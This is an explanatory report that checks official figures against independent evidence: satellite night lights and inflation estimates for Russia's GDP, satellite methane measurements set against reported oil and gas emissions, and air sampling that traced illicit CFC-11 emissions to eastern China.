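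The added light could instead come from flaring, which doesn't add income. S&P Global found that Yamal-Nenets and the neighbouring Khanty-Mansiysk region accounted for 41 percent of Russian flaring in 2022, and that flaring nationwide had been rising since 2017. In *Ecology of Authoritarianism*, the opposition politician Vladimir Milov (2025) writes that satellites have since shown record flaring, while companies' own reporting has shrunk. Hande and colleagues say they dealt with flaring, along with the aurora and clouds, but any correction has to separate flares from the lamps of the surrounding gas fields. Light therefore seems a poor measure of whether a gas region's gas output fell.

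Brightening in one region can also hide dimming elsewhere. If a gas region gives off 10 percent of a country's light and brightens by 30 percent, the national total stays flat if the rest of the country dims by 3.3 percent. Barbakadze and colleagues studied cities, which excludes most remote flares, so they could find a slowdown that doesn't show up in the national total.

### From light to a growth rate

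Analysts who agreed about the loss of light could still disagree about GDP. Reporting on the refinery study, Týden.cz's *Drony mění ekonomiku v Rusku* (2026) says that an 18 percent loss of light indicates a fall of about 11 percent in local GDP, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. Henderson and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.277, which would make the fall only about 5 percent.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards for Sweden's estimate:

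| Elasticity of GDP to light | Fall in light that gives an 8% fall in GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.277 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 13% |
| 1 | 8% |

A 26 percent fall in light should be obvious in anyone's data, but lamp replacements or an unlucky choice of months could plausibly produce much of an 8 percent fall. Outsiders need the elasticity to tell how much dimming Sweden's analysts saw.

Flat light is also consistent with a growing economy, since economists judge a country's light against that of other countries in the same year. Suppose that in a typical country light grows by 2 percent a year and GDP by 3 percent, and that the elasticity is 0.3. The economy of a country whose light did not grow would then be expected to grow by 3 − 0.3 × 2, or 2.4 percent a year. Over three years this adds up to about 7 percent, close to what Moscow reports for 2021 to 2024. The inputs are only illustrative, but they show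 that the flat total found by Hande and colleagues can't refute the official figure by itself. Hande and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that if military production rose and total light did not, the civilian economy probably declined.

### Checking growth with prices

Other economists have examined inflation instead of night lights. Statisticians calculate real GDP by dividing GDP in roubles by a price index called the deflator. If they understate inflation, they overstate growth. Suppose GDP in roubles rises by 12 percent. Real growth is 3.7 percent if inflation is 8 percent (1.12/1.08), but if inflation is 14 percent, the economy has shrunk by 1.8 percent.

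Vlasiuk and colleagues (2025) re-estimated Russian inflation and concluded that GDP fell in both 2023 and 2024. By Econbrowser's addition, their figures leave GDP about 1.5 percent below its 2021 level, while official figures put it 7.3 percent above. This seriously challenges Moscow's figures, but it is also far from the 13 percent fall since 2021 that Sweden's estimate seems to imply. The gap between the two sceptical estimates is larger than the gap between the inflation-based estimate and the official figure.

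The Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics offered four alternatives to the official growth rate for 2023, which was 3.6 percent at the time:

| Method | Growth in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Prediction from oil prices, GDP in roubles | −1.7% |
| Prediction from oil prices, GDP in dollars | −8.2% |
| GDP in roubles, corrected with Romir's price index | −8.7% |
| GDP converted into dollars | −10.8% |

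All four estimates are negative, but none is a good measure of output. The oil predictions leave out the huge rise in military spending, as the institute acknowledges. GDP in dollars falls whenever the rouble does, even if factories make as much as before. Romir, a Russian polling company, tracks mostly food and cosmetics, which by its own estimate cover about half of household spending. Its index showed inflation of 16 percent in June 2024, when official measures showed 8 to 10. That casts doubt on official consumer prices, but food prices are a poor guide to the prices of other goods in GDP, such as tanks and crude oil.

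Interest rates are a further hint that inflation was higher than reported. Malmer Stenergard notes that the central bank raised its rate to 21 percent in 2024, when reported inflation was about 10 percent. The Stockholm institute had already calculated that inflation would have to be about 16 percent for the gap between interest rates and inflation to be the same as in 2020. But a central bank might well want a wider gap when the government is spending heavily on a war, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

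All the estimates that swap in a new price index still take GDP in roubles from Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, so they check only its deflator.

### The case for using official data with caution

Such checks are getting harder. Romir's price series has stopped, and Econbrowser believes someone induced the company to stop it. Russian trade data became unavailable in 2022, and the government restricts data on oil output. Economists at the Bank of Finland and the think tank Bruegel responded with mirror statistics, which use other countries' records of their trade with Russia. Bruegel's version covers 38 economies but measures the value of the goods, not their volume.

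Mirror statistics test whether Russian figures are consistent with other countries' figures. Russian figures should also be consistent with each other, since wages, tax receipts and retail sales all tend to move with GDP in roubles. Anyone who wanted to overstate GDP in roubles would have to alter many series at once. Falsifying the deflator is easier because fewer other figures depend on it. Consistency among the figures therefore supports Rosstat's rouble totals more than its real growth rates.

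Moscow's secrecy counts against it, but it also suggests that officials find some numbers easier to hide than to fake. They do publish bad news. Official data showed GDP below its recent peak around the end of 2025, according to Econbrowser, and Ma (2026) reports in *Russia’s economy is much worse than it seems* that Vladimir Putin admitted to a contraction early in 2026. Growth during the war is also less strange than it sounds, because a government that orders thousands of tanks raises GDP even if its citizens live worse. The Stockholm institute therefore warns against reading GDP as a measure of welfare.

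Russia has probably grown less since 2021 than it reports, and it may not have grown at all. A large contraction is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Sweden's stake in the answer

Štěpán Mikula, who co-wrote the refinery study, told Czech media that autocratic regimes control their statistical reports but cannot influence what satellites measure. Moscow can't edit the satellite record, but to convert it into a growth rate, someone has to choose the years, the area, the treatment of flares and the elasticity, and that person may want a particular answer.

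Sweden supports Ukraine and wants tougher sanctions. In the article with the 8 percent figure, Malmer Stenergard called for a ban on maritime services to ships carrying Russian oil, gas or coal, and argued that Russia's economic weakness shows how well sanctions already work. *Minister for Finance in talks about latest report on Russia's economy* (2025), from Svantesson's Swedish Ministry of Finance, similarly dismisses the idea of a resilient Russian economy as propaganda. The Stockholm institute drew on data and analysis from the Kyiv School of Economics.

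The Swedish figure may still be right. Malmer Stenergard acknowledged that not everyone agrees with it, and the Stockholm institute warned that Western policymakers can be too confident of a Russian collapse. But a government with a stake in the result should have to show how it calculated the figure, just as Moscow should. Hande and colleagues promised to publish code that lets anyone download the satellite data and rerun the analysis. If Sweden did the same, a sceptic could change the start year or the elasticity and check whether the estimate still showed a contraction.

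## Satellite methane measurements and reported oil and gas emissions

Methane satellites have an advantage over night-time lights as a check on official figures because they detect the gas that governments report. Methane is the main component of natural gas and the most important greenhouse gas from human activity after carbon dioxide. It escapes from wells, pipelines, storage tanks and flares that don't burn all their gas. Satellite studies estimate that the oil and gas industry emits around 30 percent more methane than countries report to the United Nations, and the gap in some American oil fields is much larger.

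An oil company cannot tamper with a satellite, but some of the best-known satellite estimates of methane emissions rely on countries' own reports, as the estimates for Indonesia's coal mines do.

### Why standard factors miss large leaks

Officials usually calculate methane emissions from standard factors instead of measured leaks, so the choice of factor can greatly change a country's reported total. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation using high resolution inversions* (Shen, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Russia and Nigeria. Russia's reported oil and gas emissions fell from 25 million tonnes a year to about 4 million when it switched from a factor meant for developing countries to the one for developed countries. Nigeria's rose from 0.4 million tonnes to 3.3 million after it adopted a factor at the top of the recommended range. The satellite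 estimates of 9.4 million tonnes for Russia and 1.5 million for Nigeria lie between each country's old and new figures, though both estimates are very uncertain.

Emission factors can also be inaccurate because a few very large leaks can account for most emissions. Suppose a region has 1,000 well sites, of which 995 leak 1 kilogram an hour and five leak 1,000 kilograms an hour, for a total of about 6,000 kilograms an hour. A team that measures 20 sites at random has a 90 percent chance of missing all five large leaks. It would then calculate a factor of 1 kilogram an hour per site and an inventory of 1,000 kilograms an hour, a sixth of the true total. If it found one large leak, its factor would be about 51 and its inventory more than eight times too high. The errors would average out over many surveys, but most individual surveys would produce estimates that were far too low.

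### From absorbed sunlight to tonnes per hour

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. Sunlight passes down through the air and reflects off the ground back up to the satellite, where a spectrometer splits it by wavelength. The dimmer the light at methane's wavelengths compared with neighbouring ones, the more methane the light passed through. Analysts express this as the average concentration in the column of air above a patch of ground.

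The normal concentration of methane in the air is about 1,900 parts per billion, and a leaking oil field may raise it only slightly. The American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) launched a satellite, MethaneSAT, in 2024 to measure it. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) reports that MethaneSAT could measure the concentration to within 2.5 to 5.5 parts per billion over squares two kilometres across. That is less than 0.3 percent of the normal concentration. The technique fails under cloud and over dark or uneven ground. TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite launched in 2017, gets a usable reading in only about 3 percent of its attempts over land.

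A column reading gives the amount of gas in the air but not how fast it is escaping. The same plume could come from a small leak on a still day or a large leak in a strong wind, so analysts also need the wind speed. In its simplest form the calculation is

emission rate = extra methane per metre of plume × wind speed

If each metre of the plume's length holds 0.1 kilograms of extra methane and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, then 0.3 kilograms pass by every second, or about 1.1 tonnes an hour. If the wind speed was actually 4 metres per second, the true rate was about 1.4 tonnes an hour. An error in the wind speed therefore causes an equal percentage error in the emission rate. The wind speed usually comes from a weather model because few leaks have a wind gauge nearby. Williams and colleagues used the US government's forecasting model and widened their error range by 20 percent to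 allow for its errors.

*Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT* (Guanter, Roger and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version of the same idea. Software finds a plume and a person checks it. Analysts then draw boxes of increasing size around the source and calculate how much more methane the wind carries out of each box than into it. The difference must come from inside the box, so they don't need to know how much methane was already in the air upwind.

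### Single sites and whole basins

A satellite that can pick out one leaking tank generally can't measure the total for an oil field, and the reverse is also true.

| Satellite | Size of a pixel | Coverage | Smallest single leak it usually detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHGSat (14 satellites) | About 25 m | Chosen sites | About 100 kg an hour |
| Tanager-1 | About 30 m | Chosen areas | About 100 kg an hour |
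| MethaneSAT | 100 by 400 m | Strips at least 200 km wide | 500 to 1,300 kg an hour |
| TROPOMI | About 7 by 5.5 km | The whole world, daily | Only very large leaks |

GHGSat and Tanager-1 can show a company which of its sites are leaking, but they miss emissions from thousands of small sources. How much they miss is disputed. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* describes a study with fixed sensors at 940 American oil and gas facilities, where 80 to 90 percent of the methane came from leaks of less than 100 kilograms an hour. In an aerial survey of the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, by contrast, very large leaks accounted for about half of all emissions. Facilities whose owners have installed permanent sensors may be better run than most, which could explain some of the difference.

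TROPOMI and MethaneSAT can detect the combined effect of many small sources, because together these sources raise the methane concentration over a wide area. Analysts need an inversion to estimate emissions from those concentrations.

### What an inversion takes from the official figure

TROPOMI inversions usually start with a map of reported emissions as the prior. A computer model of the winds predicts what concentrations those emissions would produce, and analysts compare the prediction with what the satellite recorded. They then adjust the emissions to reduce the mismatch, but they also penalise large departures from the prior. Reduced to a single number x, the calculation used by Shen and colleagues comes down to choosing the x that minimises

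(x − prior)²/p² + (x − observation)²/o²

Here "observation" means the emission rate that the satellite readings alone would imply, p is the assumed error in the prior, and o is the error in the observation. The answer is

result = prior + A × (observation − prior), where A = p²/(p² + o²)

A, which scientists call the averaging kernel, lies between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives

result = (1 − A) × prior + A × observation

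so when the prior is a country's own report, 1 − A is the weight on the report. Suppose a country reports 1 million tonnes, the satellite alone would give 2 million, and the analysts assume that the report could be off by 0.5 million (the 50 percent error in Shen and colleagues' main calculation).

| Error in the observation (million tonnes) | A | Weight on the report | Result (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
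| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In the last row, a country that emits twice what it reports would appear to emit only 10 percent more than it reports. The result also depends on how much error the analysts assume in the report. If they assumed 75 percent instead of 50, A in the last row would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and the result would rise to 1.2 million tonnes, with no new data.

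Low values of A are common. Shen and colleagues solved for 5,651 unknowns worldwide, mostly the emissions of individual squares on a map, and the satellite data contained enough information to determine 568 of them, for an average A of about 0.1. A is much higher for the totals of large, sunny countries, where thousands of readings contribute to one estimate. It is lowest at high latitudes in winter, when there is little usable light and the inversion's estimate stays almost unchanged from the reported figure. For Indonesia's coal mines, the inversion gave 0.7 million tonnes against a reported 0.2 million, but with a range from 0.1 to 2.7 million.

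Because the prior pulls such an inversion toward the national report, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the report is right unless A is high, and disagreement is stronger evidence that it is wrong.

### The TROPOMI studies

Shen and colleagues used about 140 million TROPOMI readings from May 2018 to February 2020 to estimate that the oil and gas industry emitted 62.7 million tonnes of methane a year, give or take 11.5 million. That is roughly 30 percent more than the 47.6 million tonnes in national reports to the UN. Most of the gap came from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan. Turkmenistan, for example, reported 1.5 million tonnes, while they estimated 3.6 million.

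The researchers tested how far the result depended on the reports by repeating the inversion with other priors, including EDGAR, a database in which European Commission researchers make their own estimates from standard factors. The global total hardly changed, so it must have depended mainly on the observations, but estimates for Russia and the tropics did change with the prior. The team also compared its results with those of 24 field campaigns, in which other scientists had measured emissions from the ground or from aircraft. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.95 and no systematic difference. According to the paper, however, the campaigns were limited to North America and Europe, so they can't confirm the estimates for Turkmenistan or Venezuela.

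In a later inversion of observations from 2023, Jacob, East and colleagues estimated that global oil and gas emissions were 32 percent higher than reported, according to the Salata Institute. The United States had the largest correction, from about 8.5 million tonnes to 13.2 million. The two studies share an instrument and much of their method, so the second isn't a fully independent confirmation of the first, but it does show that the gap wasn't limited to one period.

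Their findings on Russia and coal are less consistent. The first study concluded that Russia's oil and gas figure should be doubled, and the second found it to be about right. The difference probably has more to do with the shortage of good readings than with Russia. For coal, the first study's estimate of 32.7 million tonnes nearly matched the reported 32.8 million. Shen and colleagues suggested that coal is easier to estimate because its emission factors vary less between countries and its emissions come from relatively few sites. But in the 2023 data, coal emissions were 24 percent below the reports, mainly because China's were estimated at 14 million tonnes against a reported 21.2 million. China has been moving production to surface mines, which release less methane, so its reported figure may be out of date.

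### MethaneSAT's measurements

In February 2026 the MethaneSAT project published results from 221 images of 45 regions, which together produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Measured emissions were 50 percent higher overall than in EDGAR and the inventory of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They were three times the inventory estimates where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 percent below them where it made up less. This pattern looks more like the result of applying rough emission factors to very different oil fields than of an industry simply hiding its leaks.

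The comparison also doesn't directly test government reporting in most countries. The project used the government's own inventory for the United States, but for most other countries it used EDGAR, which isn't self-reported. A large gap in Turkmenistan therefore shows that standard emission factors are inaccurate there, not that its government misreported.

The Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, the world's largest oil-producing region, had the highest emissions. Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field* (2026) gives MethaneSAT's estimate as 410 tonnes an hour, compared with 104 in the EPA's inventory. In Inside Climate News's *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, Stanford earth scientist Rob Jackson said the findings matched earlier research, but objected that the project gave single figures for the intensity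 of each basin's emissions, with no range of error. Williams and colleagues supplied ranges for six regions in May. They estimate the Permian's emissions at 408 tonnes an hour, with a 95 percent range of 303 to 516, so even the bottom of the range is nearly three times the official figure.

To estimate these totals, Williams and colleagues divided each region into squares four kilometres across and calculated which emission rates would best explain the pattern of methane in the air. Their prior was a general assumption about how emission rates vary, not an inventory of reported emissions. Because the model doesn't allow a square to have negative emissions, errors in the wind data tend to add small false emissions across the map. Williams and colleagues expect these to make up less than 15 percent of the total, which is far too little to account for a fourfold gap.

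The inventories come back in when the researchers divide the total between industries. A satellite can't tell a cow's methane from a pipeline's, so Williams and colleagues split it according to the shares in several inventories, supplemented by leaks that other instruments had located:

oil and gas emissions = measured total × oil and gas share in the inventories

How the method divides emissions between sources matters little in the Permian, where oil and gas account for about 90 percent of them. In California's San Joaquin Valley, which has many dairy farms, the measured total was 127 tonnes an hour, and the method assigned 30 tonnes, or 24 percent, to oil and gas. If the true share were 40 percent, the oil and gas figure would be 51 tonnes. In another analysis of MethaneSAT data, Mark Omara of EDF and colleagues took the shares from the 2023 TROPOMI inversion. That inversion starts from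 UN reports, so the reports indirectly affect the split.

### How far the United States under-reports

Aircraft measurements, like those from MethaneSAT, show higher emissions than reported. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) used flights with an instrument called MethaneAIR over 12 basins that produce 70 percent of the country's onshore oil and gas. It estimates that the industry there emits about 8 million tonnes of methane a year, five times the figure in the EPA's inventory.

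These measurements are reasonably consistent with the TROPOMI result, because 8 million tonnes from 70 percent of production is compatible with 13.2 million from the whole industry. TROPOMI put American oil and gas emissions only about 55 percent above the national report, and the gap here is larger mainly because of the official figures used for comparison. A fivefold gap implies that the EPA's inventory places only about 1.6 million tonnes in the areas surveyed, out of the roughly 8.5 million that the country reports. Some of the rest belongs elsewhere, in long-distance pipelines, city gas networks and other fields. But the basin comparisons use a version of the inventory that spreads the national total over a map. If that map puts too little in the producing basins, the fourfold gap in the Permian overstates how much the country as a whole under-reports.

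The national gap is probably closer to 55 percent than to 300 percent, although the prior could have biased the TROPOMI estimate low. There is stronger evidence that the official map badly understates emissions from the largest producing basins.

Comparisons between neighbouring areas avoid many of these problems, because errors in the instrument and the wind model affect both areas similarly. In the Delaware Basin, a part of the Permian that straddles the Texas-New Mexico line, Williams and colleagues found that methane equal to 3.1 percent of marketed gas escaped on the Texas side and 1.3 percent on the New Mexico side. Inside Climate News reports that New Mexico has required operators since 2021 to check regularly for leaks and limit the release of gas, while Texas has no such rules. Geology and the age of the wells may contribute to the difference, but it is what one would expect if the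 rules worked.

### Where measurements and inventories agree

Over the oil fields of Iran's Zagros mountains, MethaneSAT's district totals for methane emissions were mostly within a factor of two of those in the EDGAR inventory, and some were lower. Emissions can be high even where measurements agree with an inventory, and these fields lost methane equal to 25.5 percent of the gas they sold.

In percentages like this one, only the emissions are measured. The production figures come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and are based on reported volumes, so a country that exaggerated its gas sales would seem to leak a smaller share. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. The Zagros fields in Iran lost about six times as large a share of their marketed gas as the Amu Darya fields in Turkmenistan, which lost 4.1 percent. But the Turkmen fields emitted more than twice as much methane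 per unit of energy from oil and gas together, because the Iranian fields produce mostly oil and sell little gas.

Williams and colleagues measured more than five times the emissions in either EDGAR or a second global inventory over the part of Turkmenistan's Amu Darya region they studied. Separate detections by the non-profit Carbon Mapper support their finding. The individual plumes it had detected in the region added up to 20 tonnes an hour, nearly as much as EDGAR's total of 22 for all sources.

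GHGSat uses satellites to measure methane from individual sites. *Global Energy Sector Methane Emissions Estimated by using Facility-Level Satellite Observations*, a study led by the company's Dylan Jervis, estimates that 3,114 oil, gas and coal sites emitted 8.3 million tonnes of methane in 2023. According to a summary by AllMind, the results agreed moderately well with inventories for whole countries but very poorly for squares about 20 kilometres across. An inventory can therefore be roughly right about a country's emissions but wrong about where they occur, so inspectors who rely on it may go to the wrong places.

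Even the moderate national agreement is hard to interpret, because GHGSat's total is best read as a minimum. It is only about 9 percent of the fossil-fuel emissions that Shen and colleagues estimated, since most leaks are too small, too brief or too far from the chosen sites for the satellites to detect.

### Tests with known amounts of gas

To test these satellites, researchers release methane at a metered rate as one passes over and ask analysts who don't know the rate to estimate it. In a desert test that Evan Sherwin and colleagues published in 2023, five teams of analysts detected 71 percent of the releases, and three-quarters of their estimates were within 50 percent of the true rate. The IEA describes a more recent test at five sites, in which results from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors differed by up to a factor of ten.

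An error of 50 percent in the estimate for one leak would be serious for a company facing a fine over it, but such errors matter less for a total, provided they are random. If the estimates for 3,000 leaks of equal size each had a random error of 50 percent, the error in their sum would be under 1 percent (50/√3,000). This helps explain how GHGSat can give its total with a margin of only 3 percent. A bias common to all the estimates, such as from a weather model that always overestimates wind speed, would not average out, and a margin for random error would not include it.

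Controlled releases also somewhat overstate how well the instruments perform in ordinary use, because the desert test sites are bright and flat and the analysts know where to look. MethaneSAT's method for measuring plumes passed such tests on the MethaneAIR aircraft, but nobody can release 400 tonnes an hour to test a basin total, so researchers have to compare one measurement with another. MethaneAIR put methane losses in the Permian at 2.4 percent of gas production in 2023, close to MethaneSAT's 2.5 percent, though the two surveys defined production slightly differently. The two also share a design, a wind-transport model and many of the same scientists, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The match with recent TROPOMI inversions is more persuasive, because they use a different instrument and any that start from the official figures should have been pulled away from MethaneSAT's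 result.

### Objections about timing

The EPA correctly told Gizmodo that MethaneSAT's data don't overlap in time with any emissions data the agency has published. Williams and colleagues compared measurements from 2024 and 2025 with an inventory map for 2020, and the Permian's output grew in between. Their estimate was also generally higher than satellite estimates from 2019 and 2020, so some of the gap between the measurements and the inventory may be real growth in emissions.

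Growth since 2020 can't plausibly explain most of the gap. Even if emissions had risen by half, the official figure would be 156 tonnes an hour and the measured one would still be 2.6 times as high. The objection also doesn't apply to TROPOMI, which was already collecting data in 2018. Shen and colleagues compared its readings with reports for 2019 and found that the United States was under-reporting then too. *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends* (Estrada and Jacob, 2026) has since extended this kind of estimate to every year from 2019 to 2024, which gives the EPA overlapping years to compare.

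Judging one operator's emissions requires many satellite passes, because leaks can be intermittent and each pass captures only a moment. Jervis and colleagues found that the oil and gas sites they detected were emitting only about 15 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for coal. Three passes over such an oil or gas site would miss the leak 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If a single pass did catch the leak, taking that measurement as the site's average would overstate its emissions nearly sevenfold.

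A snapshot of a whole basin is much more reliable. If 1,000 similar sites each emit 15 percent of the time, about 150 will be emitting at any moment, give or take 11, so the total would typically be off by about 8 percent. Real leaks differ in size, which makes the error larger, but Williams and colleagues found that leaving out any single image made little difference to their regional totals.

Averaging satellite readings can't correct for bias from the time of day they are taken. These satellites depend on sunlight, and TROPOMI passes over at about 1:30 p.m. If crews release more gas during working hours, daytime readings will overstate the yearly total. MacKay and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their aircraft survey, which covered each area for about two hours. Towers and fixed sensors also work at night, so they are well suited to measuring any such bias.

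### Who owns the sensors and who pays

EDF campaigns for stricter methane rules, so it had a stake in what its $88 million satellite found. Its donors included the Bezos Earth Fund and the Ballmer Group. Williams and colleagues declare no competing interests, although several of them work for EDF. At least two EDF staff members also co-authored Shen and colleagues' TROPOMI study.

The results are still worth taking seriously. EDF has made the concentration and emission data public, so a sceptical oil company could rerun the analysis. The project also published findings that were unhelpful to a campaign, including lower-than-expected emissions in oil basins.

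GHGSat has a different conflict of interest, because it sells its measurements to oil and gas companies, among others. These customers might prefer low numbers, but the firm also gains when the public believes there are many leaks to find. GHGSat chooses where to point its satellites, and paying customers can influence that choice, so the sites it measures aren't a random sample of the industry.

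The 2023 TROPOMI inversion received public funding from the UN Environment Programme's methane observatory and NASA. Public programmes like these depend on the governments whose figures they check. It counts in the study's favour that its largest correction was to the figure of the United States, which helped fund it through NASA.

EDF launched MethaneSAT on 4 March 2024 and lost contact with it on 20 June 2025. Because the satellite was privately owned, it had no spare. Jackson noted that the project can't now show how emissions from a particular region change over time. This is a serious loss for checking companies' promises. Fifty-six oil and gas companies have pledged to cut their methane emissions to 0.2 percent of the gas they sell by 2030, a level that none of the regions MethaneSAT measured had reached. Checking whether they meet that target will now depend on other satellites. EDF's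 chief scientist, Steven Hamburg, expects new Japanese and European satellites to help, and hasn't ruled out another from EDF.

### Reporting rules in the United States and Europe

American oil and gas companies may soon have to report less about their emissions. Under President Biden, the EPA tightened its requirements for methane reports, which were to be the basis for a charge on wasted gas, as EDF described at the time. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034, and that September the EPA proposed suspending the industry's reports until then too. The Trump administration has also delayed or repealed limits on the industry's methane emissions, according to Inside Climate News.

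If the reports stop, satellites can still measure a basin's emissions, but outsiders will have no company figures to compare with the measurements. In March 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse directly asked eight large operators in the Permian for their emissions estimates and the methods behind them.

The European Union's 2024 methane regulation, by contrast, requires oil, gas and coal companies inside the EU to measure and report their emissions. As adopted, it also requires importers to show from January 2027 that their suppliers follow equivalent standards. Japan is also bringing in import rules. Such rules could make a low methane figure worth money to exporters, giving them a stronger reason to under-report.

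Satellites may be least able to check some of the exporters with the best records. In the 2023 inversion, only five major gas producers met the industry's 0.2 percent target, and Norway and Qatar were the largest of them. Both countries produce most of their gas offshore, where dark water reflects too little light for ordinary readings. In the earlier TROPOMI study, Shen and colleagues could detect offshore emissions only after the wind had carried the gas over land. For about 40 percent of those emissions, A was no higher than 0.1, so the weight on the report was at least 0.9. Norway and Qatar may well run clean operations, but their good results probably come partly from the reported figures that the satellite estimates are supposed to check.

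## Banned and restricted gases: air samples against national reports

Scientists can measure total world emissions of some industrial gases without national reports, which satellite teams often need to estimate methane emissions. The best-known case is CFC-11, which has no natural source and stays in the air for about 50 years. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, but in 2018 air samples showed that someone was probably still making thousands of tonnes a year.

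Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in cooling equipment and to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Its chlorine destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet rays, which cause skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, therefore came to require all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010.

### The global mass balance

CFC-11 emissions continue after production ends because the gas stored in old foam and cooling equipment, which scientists call the bank, keeps leaking. The bank shrinks as it leaks, so emissions should have fallen and the concentration in the air should have dropped faster every year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found instead that the decline in concentration had slowed, from a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 a year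 between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

A mass balance converts these concentrations into emissions:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys a little under 2 percent of the CFC-11 each year. The study's main calculation uses a lifetime of 57.5 years, so the amount destroyed each year is the amount in the air divided by 57.5. One part per trillion of CFC-11, spread through the whole atmosphere, weighs about 24,000 tonnes. A rough version of the calculation, in thousands of tonnes, looks like this:

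| | 2002–2012 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (parts per trillion) | about 247 | about 230 |
| Amount in the air | 5,930 | 5,520 |
| Destroyed each year | 103 | 96 |
| Yearly change in the amount in the air | −50 | −24 |
| Yearly emissions | 53 | 72 |

The researchers' own model, which treats the upper atmosphere separately, gives 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for the first period and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016. They put the increase at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

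The increase in emissions is more certain than their level. If the true lifetime were 52 years, emissions in both columns would be 10,000 or 11,000 tonnes higher, but the difference between the columns would change by only about 1,000 tonnes.

This equation doesn't include reported production, so its result doesn't depend on the report. Winds spread the gas around the world within a few years, and NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, samples it at 12 remote sites in both hemispheres. Gas from a factory will reach those sites even if the owner falsifies the accounts. An extra 13,000 tonnes adds about half a part per trillion to the air each year, and the networks measure the yearly global average to within 0.1 or 0.2 parts per trillion.

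### Slower winds and old foam

Emissions can also seem to rise if the atmosphere destroys less gas than usual. CFC-11 breaks down only after air currents carry it upwards, and those currents vary from year to year. When Montzka and colleagues simulated the actual weather, they concluded that as much as half of the apparent increase might come from changes in these currents.

Two other observations showed that emissions really had risen. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes about a year to cross the equator, so northern air contains slightly more of it. This difference grew by 50 percent after 2012, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growth. Autumn samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to contain high levels of CFC-11 together with other industrial gases after 2012, when the air had come from eastern Asia.

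Demolishing more old buildings could have released extra gas from their foam, but nothing known about foam explains how much faster the bank would have had to release gas. In 2008 the bank held about 1.42 million tonnes, so emissions of 54,000 tonnes were just under 4 percent of it. Without new production, it would have shrunk to about a million tonnes by 2016, and emissions of 67,000 tonnes would have been nearly 7 percent. This comparison depends partly on self-reported figures, since estimates of the bank start from past production. But the discrepancy was large enough for Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist not involved in the study, to call it "rogue production" (Associated Press, 2018).

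### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Atmospheric mixing makes the global total hard to hide, but it also removes most of the evidence of where the gas came from. Air from Asia blends with the air around it before it reaches Hawaii, so the Mauna Loa samples pointed to a region but couldn't show how much each country emitted.

Scientists needed stations close enough to the source to record plumes before they dispersed. Two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, lie downwind of China. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, both recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Data from stations outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions near those stations.

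A small plant nearby and a large one farther away can produce the same spike in the readings, so the researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and worked back to the emissions by inversion, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The eastern China increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and nobody has located the rest.

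Wind models can't identify the factory or even the industry that emitted a gas, but journalists and campaigners supplied some of the evidence about who was using CFC-11. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported its use by Chinese foam makers.

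### Enforcement and the fall in emissions

China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* The authorities also inspected factories and closed some illegal plants. Two papers published together in 2021 showed that emissions had fallen. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues' *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* gives the global figures below, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* gives the Chinese figures for 2008–2012 and 2019. The Chinese figure for the period in between adds the increase that Rigby and colleagues found.

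| Period | World (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (China: 2014–2017) | 69 ± 10 | about 14 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The global margins are wide mostly because the gas's lifetime is uncertain. That uncertainty affects every row alike, so the figures can still show a change. The drop from 2018 to 2019 alone was 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000. It came before the pandemic, so lockdowns can't explain it.

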